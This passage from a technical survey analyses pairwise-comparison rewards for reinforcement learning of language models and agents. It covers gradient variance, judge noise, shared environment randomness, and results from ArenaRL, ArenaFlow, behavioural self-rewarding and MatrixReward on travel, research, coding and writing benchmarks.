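By symmetry, the two halves of the pair term have the same average, so the expected value of $\hat g$ equals that of $S_1\,P(y_1\succ y_2)$. This is the gradient of the policy's win rate against a frozen copy of itself, which produces $y_2$. The estimate is therefore unbiased for the self-play objective that Swamy and colleagues use, in which the loss at each step is the negative of the preference over the current policy.

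With ordinary rewards, the usual advice is to leave the rollout's own reward out of the baseline, because subtracting the full group mean makes the gradient too small by a factor of $(G-1)/G$. But with win rates, the full mean already gives the gradient the correct scale, and leaving out the rollout's own win rate makes it too large by a factor of $G/(G-1)$. Adjusting the learning rate can compensate for either factor.

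Knowing the baseline exactly hardly reduces the noise. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, when two rollouts are close in quality, the probability of a win is about one half plus a quarter of the difference in their strengths. Substituting this into the pair formula gives GRPO's formula, with the strengths divided by four as rewards. The noise now comes from which opponents the policy happens to sample instead of from the baseline. For example, plan B wins 56.7 per cent of its matches on average against A, C and D. If the policy had written a second copy of A instead of D, B's average would be 41.7 per cent and its advantage would be negative.

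### Noise from the judge

The verdicts add noise of their own. Let $\sigma^2$ be the average variance of a verdict around its true probability, and $s^2$ the average squared length of $S_i$. If the judge's errors are independent from match to match and unrelated to the length of $S_i$, their contribution to the variance of $\hat g$ for one prompt is

$$\text{all pairs: }\frac{s^2\sigma^2}{G(G-1)},\qquad\text{one random anchor: }\frac{s^2\sigma^2}{G-1}.$$

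Judge noise shrinks roughly as $1/G^2$ when every pair of rollouts in a group of $G$ is compared, and as $1/G$ when one rollout serves as an anchor and each of the others is compared only with it. With eight rollouts, the anchor method has eight times the judge noise but uses a quarter of the calls (7 instead of 28). Adjusted for the number of calls, it is twice as noisy, because a verdict between two ordinary rollouts gives information about both, while a verdict against an anchor gives information about only one.

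The choice of anchor also adds noise, because every match in a group is against the same opponent and an unusual one affects them all. In general, this noise averages out only with more prompts, not with a larger group. The effect is small when the rollouts are similar in quality, because the choice of opponent then hardly changes which answers do better.

Under a round robin, judge noise takes the same form as the last term of the error formula, so it adds to $c_3$ and raises the best group size. In the travel example, the average variance of a verdict is 0.195, while the variance of the true win rates is 0.036, so judge noise would make up most of that term. The compute needed for judging grows with the square of the group size, which lowers the best group size. Suppose we use the GSM8K ratios, ignore judge noise and assume that each verdict takes a tenth as much compute as a rollout. The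 best group size for a fixed amount of total compute then falls from 18 to 5.

When the rollouts are equally good, GRPO's division by the standard deviation undoes much of the noise reduction from a round robin. The noise in the update then shrinks only as $1/G$, even though the judge has compared every pair.

### Comparisons and scores at equal cost

The $1/G^2$ rate looks like an advantage of comparing, but it mostly reflects the number of calls. A round robin takes $G(G-1)/2$ of them. If the developer instead used the same number of calls to score each rollout $(G-1)/2$ times, with independent noise of variance $\sigma_p^2$ in each score, the judge noise in the gradient would be

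$$\frac{2s^2\sigma_p^2}{(G-1)^2},$$

which shrinks at the same rate.

Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, prove the general version of this result, which answers the question posed in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* They estimate the hidden qualities of $d$ items from $n$ judgements with normally distributed noise. Given enough judgements, the smallest achievable error depends on $d$ and $n$ in the same way for scores and comparisons. Only the constants differ, and they depend on the noise per judgement and the range of qualities. If a judge is better at scoring than at comparing, a larger group or more judgements therefore won't make comparison the better choice.

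For the travel plans, we can compute the signal-to-noise ratio as the sum of the squared true advantages, before any division, over the total variance the judge adds. As before, the noise in the scores has a standard deviation of 0.03.

| Method | Judge calls | Plans the judge reads | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One score per plan | 4 | 4 | 0.19 |
| Two scores per plan | 8 | 8 | 0.37 |
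| Three scores per plan | 12 | 12 | 0.56 |
| One verdict per pair | 6 | 12 | 0.56 |

Six comparisons provide as much information as twelve scores, but each comparison requires the judge to read two plans, so both methods require the same amount of reading. If the judge needs to see each pair in both orders to reach this accuracy, scoring requires less reading. These figures depend on the invented judge, and a judge that is much better at comparing would change the result.

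Shah and colleagues measured how noisy individual human judgements are. They gave seven tasks to workers on Amazon's crowdsourcing platform, with 100 workers per task, and randomly assigned each worker to either score items or compare them. They then turned the scores into comparisons by checking which of two consecutive items had the higher score.

| Task | Errors when comparing | Errors when scoring | Median time comparing | Median time scoring |
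|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 17% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages in photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 20% | 84 s | 144 s |
| Spelling mistakes | 40% | 42% | 316 s | 525 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 29% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Quality of slogans | 44% | 42% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Relevance of images | 31% | 35% | 105 s | 185 s |

The last two tasks have no correct answers, so the figures for them show how often workers disagreed. Comparing was more accurate on all five tasks with correct answers, though by only two points on spelling. It had no advantage for judging slogans, the task most like judging open-ended writing.

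Shah and colleagues also combined the answers of five workers at a time on three of the tasks. For distances, the squared error of the estimated qualities was about half as large with comparisons (0.168 against 0.330), and for notes it was somewhat smaller (0.444 against 0.508). For spelling, where the two kinds of judgement were almost equally noisy, the errors were nearly the same (0.358 against 0.350). These results agree with the theory. Comparisons also saved the workers time, but they don't save a language model time, because it has to process both answers in every comparison.

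The choice of pairs also affects the error. Shah and colleagues show that, for a fixed number of comparisons, the error grows with the square of the number of items in a round robin, with a single anchor, or in a sparse but well-connected schedule where each item meets only a few others. In a chain, where each item meets only its neighbours, the worst-case error grows at least with the cube. They also give a more precise formula, proved for measured differences and conjectured for verdicts. For eight rollouts and the same number of comparisons, the formula gives an error 1.75 times that of a round robin for repeated matches against one anchor, and three times for a chain. Repeating matches against one anchor could therefore recover much of what Aggarwal and colleagues gained by judging all pairs, provided a single score per rollout describes the judge's preferences well.

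### Errors that more comparisons leave in place

The calculations above assume that the judge's errors are independent across matches. But a judge that misreads plan B's fares when comparing it with A will probably misread them when comparing it with C and D too. All three verdicts then share the same mistake, so adding more opponents doesn't average it out. If such mistakes are random from one rollout to the next, their effect on the gradient shrinks as $1/G$ instead of $1/G^2$.

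Adding comparisons doesn't reduce the effect of a judge's consistent preference. Suppose the judge likes plan D's confident tone, which adds 15 percentage points to D's chance of winning each match. D's expected win rate rises from 25 to 40 per cent, while C's falls from 41.7 to 36.7, so the worst plan overtakes the third-best. Noise sometimes hides this reversal when there are few comparisons, so adding more makes the update follow it more reliably. The result is still an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the judge's preferences, but not of the gradient of the plans' quality.

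### Giving every rollout the same luck

The remaining source of noise is the environment. *Luck Is Not Skill* (Sakib, 2026) studies a remedy that simulation researchers have long used, which is to expose all rollouts in a group to the same random events. If one rollout's first request to a hotel-search tool fails, so does every other rollout's first request to that tool. The policy still samples each rollout independently, and each group gets a new set of events.

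Let $\sigma_{\text{env}}^2$ be the part of the reward variance that the events explain, and $\sigma_{\text{pol}}^2$ the rest. The variance of the difference between two rewards is then

$$2(\sigma_{\text{env}}^2+\sigma_{\text{pol}}^2)\ \text{with separate events},\qquad 2\sigma_{\text{pol}}^2\ \text{with shared events}.$$

Lowering the variance of reward differences does not guarantee a lower variance of the gradient, even though the gradient consists of those differences multiplied by differences in direction. In Sakib's counterexample, a policy chooses between two actions with equal probability, and only one of them is correct. The grader marks 10 per cent of correct answers as wrong, either separately for each rollout or for the whole group of eight at once. Sharing the error lowers the variance of reward differences from 0.495 to 0.450 but raises the variance of the gradient from 0.0026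 to 0.0058.

When the rollouts share the error, the grader rejects every correct answer in a tenth of the groups, and those groups contribute nothing. Otherwise it rejects scattered answers, and most groups still point the right way. In this example every pair with different answers pushes the single parameter in the same direction, so losing a whole group costs a lot. Sakib proves that, for this kind of grading error, sharing lowers the gradient variance exactly when

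$$G^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\|g_0\|^2\big]<\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i\in C}\|S_i-\bar S\|^2\Big].$$

Here $g_0$ is the gradient the group would give without grading errors, $C$ is the set of truly correct rollouts in the group, and $\bar S$ is the average direction of all the group's rollouts. Sharing helps when the correct rollouts point in very different directions, because their separate errors would then not cancel out.

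When every rollout in a group is correct, it is always better for the grader's errors to be shared across the group than to be separate. With separate errors at a rate of 10 per cent, the grader accepts some rollouts and rejects others in 57 per cent of such groups of eight. If it rejects one of the eight, GRPO gives that rollout an advantage of −2.47 and the others +0.35, although all eight should get the same advantage. With shared errors, the grader accepts or rejects all eight, so the group produces no update.

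Sakib tested both designs on a 2-billion-parameter agent that handled customer requests in a simulated back office with 13 tools. In one condition, 25 per cent of tool calls failed or returned faulty results. In the other, the grader rejected 10 per cent of correct results. In the first condition, the tool faults explained 33 to 38 per cent of the reward variance at the start of training and 44 to 53 per cent at the end.

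At all eight checkpoints, sharing lowered the variance of the mean-centred gradient, by 21 to 30 per cent under grading errors and by 40 to 63 per cent under tool faults. The condition above held easily, since its left side was about a fifth to a quarter of its right. With standardised advantages and importance weights, which bring the gradient closer to the real training update, sharing helped in 15 of 16 cases.

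The effect on learning was less clear. Sakib's criteria, set before nearly all of the runs, were an average improvement in success of at least 0.03 over training and all three pairs of runs favouring shared events. Under tool faults, the average improvement was 0.037, but one pair very slightly favoured separate events. Final success was 66.8 per cent with shared events and 61.8 per cent with separate ones. Under grading errors, the average improvement was only 0.003. Repeating one of the grading-error runs on different hardware changed its result by 0.05, more than the average effect in either condition.

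Shared events can also leave a group with nothing to learn from, if the same faults make every rollout fail and all the rewards are equal. Under tool faults, rewards were identical within more than half of the groups with shared events, compared with about 13 per cent of the groups with separate ones. Only one training run with shared events did slightly worse than its counterpart over the course of training, and most of the checkpoints with lower gradient variance came from that run.

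## Results on agents that plan, search and write code

A judge has more to compare, and much more to read, when it evaluates agents than when it evaluates ordinary chat models. The main evidence that pairwise comparison works for training agents comes from ArenaRL, which Zhang and colleagues tested on two benchmarks they built for it.

### ArenaRL on travel planning and research

Open-Travel contains five kinds of request, all in Chinese: planning a route with several stops, planning a one-day trip, planning a multi-day trip, comparing means of transport, and searching for nearby places. The agent has six tools. Amap, Alibaba's map service, provides place search and navigation, while a language model generates fictional flight and train timetables. Open-DeepResearch asks the agent to search the web and then write a technical document, develop a research plan or explain a complex subject.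 The test sets contain 250 travel requests and 100 research requests, each with a reference answer from a strong closed model.

For each benchmark, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base, an 8-billion-parameter model, on about 2,600 example solutions. They then ran reinforcement learning on 1,626 requests for the travel benchmark and 2,216 for the research benchmark. ArenaRL used its seeded bracket to rank rollouts in groups of 16 for travel and 8 for research, with Qwen3-Max as the judge. Two baselines, GRPO and GSPO, started from the same fine-tuned model and used pointwise scores from the same judge. GSPO is a variant of GRPO that clips the probability ratio of the whole rollout instead of each token's.

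At test time, Qwen3-Max and Claude Sonnet 4 compared every output with the reference answer. The scores are the outputs' average win rates, with ties left out rather than counted as half a win.

| Model | Open-Travel | Open-DeepResearch | Research requests with a valid answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | 16.4 | 16.7 | 32% |
| … trained with GRPO | 16.4 | 25.2 | 17% |
| … trained with GSPO | 17.2 | 25.2 | 21% |
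| … trained with ArenaRL | 41.8 | 64.3 | 99% |

A travel score of 41.8 means the model still lost to the reference answers more often than it won. But its lead of about 25 points over the baselines is far too large to come from the choice of test requests.

One published example compares the fine-tuned model with the ArenaRL model on a request for a two-day hiking trip from Chengdu to Qingcheng Back Mountain for two people, on 600 yuan each. The fine-tuned model looks up the location of the mountain and of Chengdu, and its plan sends the hikers back to Chengdu for the night. The ArenaRL model looks up five sights on the mountain, works out a walking route between them and suggests guesthouses nearby. However, it gives a total of 460 to 610 yuan per person, while the items it lists add up to between 560 and 860, an error that a program could have caught.

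Performance rose with group size, from 20.8 with two rollouts to 41.8 with sixteen. The score with two rollouts is only 4.4 points above the fine-tuned model, a gap too small to distinguish reliably from chance with 250 requests, though Zhang and colleagues take it as proof that even a single pair gives a useful signal. Half of the rise from eight to sixteen rollouts comes from one-day trips, where the score went from 34.9 to 58.0, while the score for nearby places fell slightly. Zhang and colleagues attribute the improvement to wider exploration, since a larger group is more likely to contain an excellent plan.

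The language-model judges agreed with human evaluators on 73.9 per cent of outcomes. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the gains don't simply come from overfitting to the training judge. The agreement rate only partly supports this, because it doesn't show whether the judges favoured ArenaRL's outputs more often than people did when the two disagreed.

Amap also tried the method on its own business data. Tongyi Lab reports that the "core business metric" for open-ended planning rose from 69 to 80 per cent. It also reports that accuracy on place searches with explicit criteria "improved by 75% to 83%", which probably means a rise from 75 to 83 per cent. Tongyi Lab doesn't define the metric or describe the baseline, so these figures show that Amap found the method useful but not how much of the gain came from comparisons.

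### What the comparison with GRPO isolates

The baselines' judge scored only their final answers, while ArenaRL's judge also assessed the reasoning and tool calls. Its prompt gave these 60 per cent of the total score for travel and 50 per cent for research. The test judges assess them too, so the baselines never received a reward for much of what the benchmarks measure.

Later runs by the same team partly separate the two differences. *ArenaFlow* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) applied two earlier pairwise methods to the agent tasks, Writing-Zero's random anchor and Pref-GRPO's win rate over all pairs, with a judge that compared only the final answers. Both runs began with supervised fine-tuning. The research columns below average the three criteria that concern the process and the four that concern the answer.

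| Training | What the judge reads | Open-Travel | Research, process | Research, answer | Valid answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, pointwise scores | Answers | 16.4 | 30.4 | 21.3 | 17% |
| Writing-Zero, random anchor | Answers | 25.8 | 44.9 | 36.4 | 88% |
| Pref-GRPO, all pairs | Answers | 32.2 | 53.1 | 43.0 | 96% |
| ArenaRL, seeded bracket | Answers and process | 41.8 | 72.9 | 57.9 | 99% |

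Comparing answers alone accounts for 15.8 of the 25.4 points by which ArenaRL beats GRPO on travel, and 22.1 of the 39.1 points on research. The rest could come from showing the judge the process behind each answer, but ArenaRL also uses a different match schedule and graded scores. No experiment showed a pointwise judge the process, so we don't know how much of the gap GRPO would have closed with the same information.

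GRPO's travel score is also suspiciously low. It is no better than the fine-tuned model's, whereas pointwise training raised most scores in the chat experiments of Aggarwal and colleagues. Discriminative collapse could explain the low score, but so could poor tuning of the GRPO baseline.

A difference in group size is unlikely to explain the travel results. The original paper doesn't give the baselines' group size, but *ArenaFlow* lists GRPO with groups of 16 and one judge call per rollout. The GRPO scores in *ArenaFlow* match those in the original paper on all five travel tasks, so both sets almost certainly come from the same run. The group size for the research baselines is still unclear.

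The research scores also need correcting because they count only valid answers. GRPO's 25.2 per cent is based on 17 outputs, with a standard error of about ten points, so its apparent gain over the fine-tuned model could be chance. The 17 requests it finished may not be typical either. Much of ArenaRL's advantage on research comes from finishing the task more often. If an invalid answer counted as a loss, ArenaRL would score 64 per cent, while GRPO and GSPO would score 4 and 5 per cent, no better than the fine-tuned model.

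Most of the failures occurred because the agent filled its context window, the maximum amount of text it can process, before it wrote an answer. Zhang and colleagues point to the many long examples in the fine-tuning data, while Tongyi Lab's announcement attributes the failures to a bias towards length in traditional training. Comparisons of answers alone raised the valid rate to 88 and 96 per cent, so correcting this didn't require showing the judge the agent's process. A missing answer presumably loses its match, but it should also get a very low pointwise score, so it is unclear why training with GRPO didn't correct the problem. A program can detect a missing answer, so adding a simple penalty to the baselines would have made the comparison with them fairer.

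A test on Deep Research Bench avoids several of these problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had no part in the training, graded only the reports, comparing them with reference reports on comprehensiveness, depth, readability and how well they followed instructions. GRPO scored 28.6, Pref-GRPO 34.1 and ArenaRL 37.6. The methods rank in the same order as on the team's own benchmark, but the gaps between them are much smaller.

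### Training without a supervised start

The ArenaRL model in that last test was not first fine-tuned on example solutions. It started from Qwen3-8B, which follows instructions but has no special training in these tasks. It scored 35.9 on travel and 54.7 on research, compared with 41.8 and 64.3 for the version that was fine-tuned first. It still produced valid research answers 99 per cent of the time.

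The travel tasks show what the examples contributed:

| Start | Route with stops | Nearby places | Transport | One-day trip | Multi-day trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 32.1 | 66.1 | 31.7 | 58.0 | 21.0 |
| Direct | 30.6 | 47.0 | 20.9 | 42.6 | 38.4 |

Fine-tuning helped most on one-day trips and nearby places, but the score on multi-day trips was much lower after it. Zhang and colleagues had left multi-day trips out of the examples to test generalisation. Imitating solutions to the other tasks may have made the model less able to plan longer trips, and reinforcement learning didn't undo this.

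The direct runs also varied. The later run reached 47 per cent on nearby places in 120 steps, while the earlier run peaked at 71 per cent after 160 steps. Some of the difference may come from the earlier run's extra steps and from reporting its peak score.

### Rewarding the steps that decided a match

ArenaRL gives every step of a rollout the same advantage, so when a plan wins because of one well-chosen search, training also reinforces its ten routine steps. *ArenaFlow* keeps the seeded bracket but has the judge identify the steps that decided each match. Steps identified in later rounds count more, because they helped to beat stronger opponents. The weight of a step identified in round $m$ of a bracket with $D$ rounds is proportional to $e^{\eta m/D}$. With $\eta=1$ and four rounds, a step identified in the final counts about twice as much as one identified in the first round.

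The method adds up these weights for each step $k$ of rollout $i$ and divides by the highest total in the rollout. This gives a number $g_i^k$ between 0 and 1, which changes the advantage to

$$A_i^k=A_i+\max(A_i,0)\,g_i^k.$$

A decisive step in a highly ranked rollout can therefore receive twice the advantage of an ordinary step. Rollouts with negative advantages keep those advantages unchanged, even if they won an early match.

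The judge also writes reusable strategies, called skills. The method stores them, tracks how often they contribute to decisive steps, and inserts the three most suitable into the policy's prompt for later requests. For example, one skill for scenic driving trips is to look up each attraction by its official name, check whether the ticket includes the cable car, and present an itemised budget.

With step credit and stored skills, the direct-start model scored 55.4 on travel and 69.1 on research, compared with 35.9 and 54.7 for ArenaRL. Its travel score fell to 48.6 without step credit and to 41.2 without the skills, so the skills contributed more. They also make the comparison with ArenaRL harder to interpret, because Qwen3-Max, a stronger model than the policy, extracts them from the matches it judges. The policy therefore receives written advice on what its judge rewards. Giving ArenaRL's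 policy the same advice would show how much of the gain comes from better training.

The result doesn't depend on one judge, though. Training gave 56.8 with GPT-5 as the judge and 59.6 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Three human annotators also labelled the decisive steps in 200 comparisons. Measured against their labels, the judge identified these steps with 82 per cent precision and 77 per cent recall.

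### Comparing attempts at the same bug

Software agents can use tests, but a test result treats all failures alike. One attempt may find the faulty function and make a small mistake in the repair, while another never opens the right file. If all eight attempts in a group fail, their rewards are equal and training learns nothing from them. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* uses comparisons to recover a signal from such groups. Its method, behavioural self-rewarding, has six steps:

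1. The policy makes eight attempts at a programming task, and tests mark each one as a pass ($y_i=1$) or a fail ($y_i=0$).
2. A program removes the agent's reasoning from each record, keeps its actions and shortens long tool results.
3. The policy itself acts as judge and compares attempts that had the same test result. It picks a winner and rates its preference as slight, clear or strong, which gives the verdict a weight of 1, 2 or 3.
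4. The method fits Bradley–Terry strengths to the weighted verdicts, with a penalty on large values.
5. It standardises the strengths within the set and ignores any attempt within half a standard deviation of the average.
6. It compresses and centres the remaining values, rescales them to a number $q_i$ between −1 and 1, and adds a small multiple to the test result.

The final reward is

$$R_i=y_i+a_y\,q_i,\qquad a_0+a_1<1,$$

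where $a_0$ applies to failed attempts and $a_1$ to successful ones. A passing attempt gets at least $1-a_1$ and a failing one at most $a_0$, so no preference can put a failure above a success. The main experiments used $a_0=0.15$ and $a_1=0$, which means that the policy compared only failures.

The size of the bonus also matters because these experiments, unlike GRPO, did not divide the advantage by the standard deviation. Each attempt's advantage is its reward minus the average reward of the other seven. If all eight fail, the best failure gets an advantage of at most about 0.17, whereas the only success in a group gets 1. A failure can still become more likely when one attempt passes, because the best failure has an advantage of about +0.03 if it receives the full bonus of 0.15.

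For sets of up to four attempts, the judge compares every pair. For larger sets of $n$ attempts, it uses a Swiss tournament with $\lceil\log_2 n\rceil+2$ or $n-1$ rounds, whichever is smaller. Eight failed attempts take five rounds of four matches, or 20 comparisons instead of the 28 needed to compare every pair. The judge sees each matched pair once, in random order.

The researchers trained Qwen3 models on 4,578 tasks and tested them on two sets of real software issues and on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. Each cell gives the percentage of tasks solved, first after training on test results alone and then with self-rewarding added.

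| Model and training steps | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench-Live Lite | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, 270 steps | 31.0 → 33.2 | 7.1 → 8.7 | 7.1 → 7.9 |
| 14 billion, 400 steps | 32.1 → 34.7 | 6.3 → 8.1 | 6.7 → 8.2 |
| 32 billion, 270 steps | 34.4 → 35.5 | 7.7 → 8.6 | 4.9 → 5.6 |

All nine differences favour self-rewarding, but they are small and come from only three pairs of trained models. On Terminal-Bench, they amount to two to four extra successes in 267 attempts. The standard deviations reported for the two sets of software issues come from testing the same model repeatedly, not from repeating the training.

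Random bonuses of the same size gave 30.9 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, no better than the baseline, so the ranking itself seems to matter. Comparing only successes gave 32.0 per cent, and comparing both sets gave 33.1, no better than comparing only failures. The extra judging lengthened training by about 20 per cent. The smaller model did better after 270 steps with self-rewarding than after 400 without it, so using that time for more training steps wouldn't have been better.

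When the policy acts as judge, it sees the reference patch, a known correct repair that it doesn't see while working on the task. The comparisons therefore pass on some information about the solution that the baseline never receives. Hiding the patch from the judge would show how well the policy can assess its own work unaided. Even with the patch, the judge was far from reliable. On samples of 200 comparisons, its agreement with Kimi K2.5, a stronger outside model, was generally between 0.6 and 0.7 on a measure where random guessing would score about 0.5, and it declined later in training.

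Neither scoring each attempt against a rubric nor ranking the whole set at once clearly helped in early tests. These versions weren't tuned, though, so the results are only weak evidence that comparing pairs works better.

*Beyond Success and Failure* (2026) also uses separate preferences among successes and among failures to train agents that operate a computer through its graphical interface. Its 8-billion-parameter model completed 50.0 per cent of tasks on the OSWorld benchmark, 7.3 percentage points more than the model it started from.

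Tests can also distinguish good steps from bad ones without a judge. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) copies the software environment at selected steps of an attempt and has the agent continue differently from there. The difference between the two final results is used as the original step's advantage. A 14-billion-parameter policy trained this way solved 41.7 per cent of SWE-bench Verified, against 36.7 per cent with ordinary GRPO and the same training time. The gain is about twice that of self-rewarding, though the training set-ups differ. A travel plan has no final test, so the method doesn't replace comparisons on open-ended tasks.

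### How much of a long rollout the judge can read

A pairwise judge has to fit two rollouts into its context window. According to *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026), which tests judges on research reports, most open models can't fit more than two reports at once. Ranking a whole group in a single call, which *AgentTune* (2026) offers in its toolkit for training agents, therefore suits shorter rollouts better. Even when both reports fit, the judge may choose the wrong one. One pairwise preference model with 8 billion parameters picked the better of two reports only 38.75 per cent of the time, below the 50 per cent expected from random guessing.

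Developers shorten the rollouts in different ways. ArenaRL gives its judge the reasoning, tool calls and answer but not the tool results, so the judge can't check a fare in a plan against the search results. Behavioural self-rewarding removes the reasoning and keeps errors and short tool results. This makes it harder for an agent to win by sounding sensible, but it also hides the agent's reasons for each step from the judge.

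A judge can also look up the details it needs. In *SeekJudge* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), one component condenses the record of a computer-use agent, and others search it for evidence until they reach a verdict. The judge assesses one rollout at a time. The researchers report that training on its verdicts matched or surpassed training on the environment's own rules, so training on long rollouts doesn't necessarily require comparisons.

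Selective reading and comparison seem to work well together for evaluating research reports. *CompareDR* (2026) describes an evaluator that compares linked passages from two reports and checks some of the evidence. Its judgements matched people's on 86 per cent of 80 pairs. On 119 deliberate revisions of reports, it scored 64.2 for recognising how quality had changed, compared with 37.8 for pointwise scoring with the same coverage. Rollouts late in training differ only slightly, so these revisions resemble them more closely than pairs of reports from different systems do.

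The cost figures in *ArenaFlow* show what longer inputs do to the price of a verdict. They cover eight travel requests with sixteen rollouts each:

| Method | Judge calls | Tokens | Tokens per call | Training time relative to GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 128 | 0.29 million | 2,300 | 1.0 |
| Pref-GRPO | 960 | 3.87 million | 4,000 | 2.1 |
| ArenaRL | 240 | 1.52 million | 6,300 | 1.3 |

A call in ArenaRL uses over half as many tokens again as one in Pref-GRPO, because the judge reads the process as well as the answers. The bracket more than makes up for this by needing a quarter of the calls. (The count of 240 allows only one call per match.)

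*AgentTune* advises against calling a large judge for every rollout during training, on the grounds that the delay is too high for a small gain in signal. ArenaRL takes a third longer to train, which looks modest given its lead on travel tasks. But its 1.52 million tokens would also be enough for five pointwise scores per answer, and the GRPO baseline used only one.

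## Results on writing and general questions

Ordinary requests for text are easier to judge than agent tasks because the judge reads only two answers, without records of tool calls. This makes it practical to test many methods side by side. Shen and colleagues tested an unusually large number, training the same model separately with each of sixteen methods, including their own, MatrixReward.

### One win rate per criterion

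MatrixReward computes each rollout's win rate separately for each criterion in a rubric. Before training, a language model writes three to five criteria for each request and rates each criterion's importance from 1 to 3. During training, the judge compares every pair of rollouts on every criterion and may declare a tie. The results form a matrix whose entry $M_{ik}$ is rollout $i$'s win rate on criterion $k$.

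The method then weights the criteria. One part of the weight is the stored importance. The other comes from the matrix:

$$a_k\propto\sigma_k\sum_{\ell\neq k}(1-\rho_{k\ell}),$$

where $\sigma_k$ is the spread of the rollouts' rescaled win rates on criterion $k$, and $\rho_{k\ell}$ is the correlation between criteria $k$ and $\ell$. A criterion therefore counts for more if it separates the rollouts and doesn't duplicate the others. A least-squares rule decides how to mix the two parts for each group.

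To turn the matrix into one reward per rollout, the method scales and weights the columns and takes the best and worst value in each. The best values describe an imaginary ideal rollout, and the worst values an imaginary bad one. If $D_i^+$ is rollout $i$'s distance from the ideal and $D_i^-$ its distance from the bad one, the reward is

$$r_i=\frac{D_i^-}{D_i^++D_i^-}.$$

Suppose the judge compares the four travel plans on three equally important criteria and reaches these invented results:

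| Plan | Easy connections | Scenery | Lasts four days | Weighted average | Distance reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| B | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| C | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

All four plans last four days, so that criterion gets no weight and the other two get half each. Plan A is 0.67 from the ideal and 1.05 from the bad plan (leaving out a scale factor that cancels), so its reward is 1.05/1.72, or 0.61. Plan B has the same average but gets 0.67 because it does well on both weighted criteria.

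Shen and colleagues prefer distances because an average lets a gain on one criterion cancel a loss on another. Distances only partly prevent this, and among weak plans they give balanced plans lower scores instead of higher ones. With the same extremes in the group, a plan with win rates of 0.33 on both criteria would score 0.33, while one with 0.67 and 0 would score 0.39.

### Sixteen methods with the same judge

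Shen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B for 480 steps on 2,560 general requests, sampling eight responses per request. The same open-weight model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, was the judge in both training and the benchmarks, so the scores partly measure how well each policy learned that judge's preferences. The table shows seven of the methods. DAPO, the best of the standard pointwise methods, refines GRPO in several ways, including skipping groups of responses that all receive the same reward. The last column gives the average for a second policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

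| Method | Judge calls per group | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard v2 | WildBench | WritingBench | Average | Second policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MatrixReward | 112 | 85.35 | 41.23 | 61.83 | 63.66 | 63.02 | 49.84 |
| RRC-SCR (win rate over all pairs) | 28 | 83.60 | 39.98 | 60.59 | 63.00 | 61.79 | 48.04 |
| Ranking over all pairs | 28 | 83.08 | 40.93 | 60.36 | 61.58 | 61.49 | 47.67 |
| ArenaRL, with a round robin instead of a bracket | 56 | 76.04 | 34.82 | 61.87 | 61.73 | 58.62 | 47.04 |
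| Tournament-GRPO | not given | 76.56 | 33.66 | 59.63 | 61.43 | 57.82 | 46.58 |
| DAPO, pointwise | 8 | 68.22 | 33.45 | 61.07 | 61.63 | 56.09 | 39.93 |
| GRPO, pointwise | 8 | 63.85 | 33.08 | 60.16 | 61.98 | 54.77 | 38.28 |

Every pairwise method beat both pointwise methods on average, with both policies. Another run isolates the effect of comparison more cleanly. Shen and colleagues filled the matrix with separate scores for each rollout, then applied the same weighting and distance formula. This run averaged 57.86, about five points below the version that used comparisons.

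However, nearly all of the advantage comes from two benchmarks. RRC-SCR leads DAPO by 15.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 6.5 on Arena-Hard, but by only 1.4 on WritingBench, and it trails by 0.5 on WildBench. With the second policy, AlpacaEval 2 alone accounts for 93 per cent of the lead. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard compare each answer with another model's, while WritingBench scores each answer on its own. A pairwise test may be more sensitive to real improvements, but the policies may also have learned what wins comparisons with this judge. The scores can't distinguish between these explanations.

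Tournament-GRPO scored lower than the ranking over all pairs, which casts doubt on schedules that use few judge calls. This gap also comes almost entirely from AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. The method did no better than the matrix filled with separate scores. Shen and colleagues don't give the number of brackets per group, so the tournament may have used far fewer judge calls.

The choice between win rates and ranks hardly mattered. RRC-SCR and the ranking over all pairs use the same kind of verdict on the same number of pairs, and their averages differ by 0.3 points with one policy and 0.4 with the other. Converting pointwise scores into ranks, as Choi and colleagues' GOPO does, didn't help either. GOPO averaged 53.5, slightly below GRPO.

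MatrixReward's lead over RRC-SCR is less secure. Shen and colleagues tried ten other ways of weighting the criteria or combining them into a reward, and only two beat RRC-SCR's single overall verdict per pair. A plain weighted average of the matrix scored 59.83. Judging each criterion separately is therefore not enough to improve the result, and part of the winning formula's 1.2-point lead may come from picking the best of many variants on the same benchmarks. Without repeated training runs, we can't tell how much of the lead is due to chance.

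MatrixReward also requires more judging. Its judge processed 2.00 billion tokens, compared with 0.58 billion for RRC-SCR and 0.07 billion for DAPO. Asking for all the verdicts on a pair in a single call reduced MatrixReward's total to 0.52 billion tokens, still about eight times DAPO's, and lowered its average score to 62.23, still the second-best result. With the same number of tokens, a pointwise judge could score each rollout about eight times, but Shen and colleagues didn't test this. Song and colleagues found that averaging just four scores made a clear difference.

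### Counting wins and repairing cycles

RRC-SCR came second in that test with a simple reward, the number of other rollouts in the group that a rollout beats. Wang and colleagues, who introduced the method in *RRC*, also have the judge compare each pair eight times, take the majority verdict, and then remove any cycles. Shen and colleagues left out both the repeated comparisons and the cycle removal.

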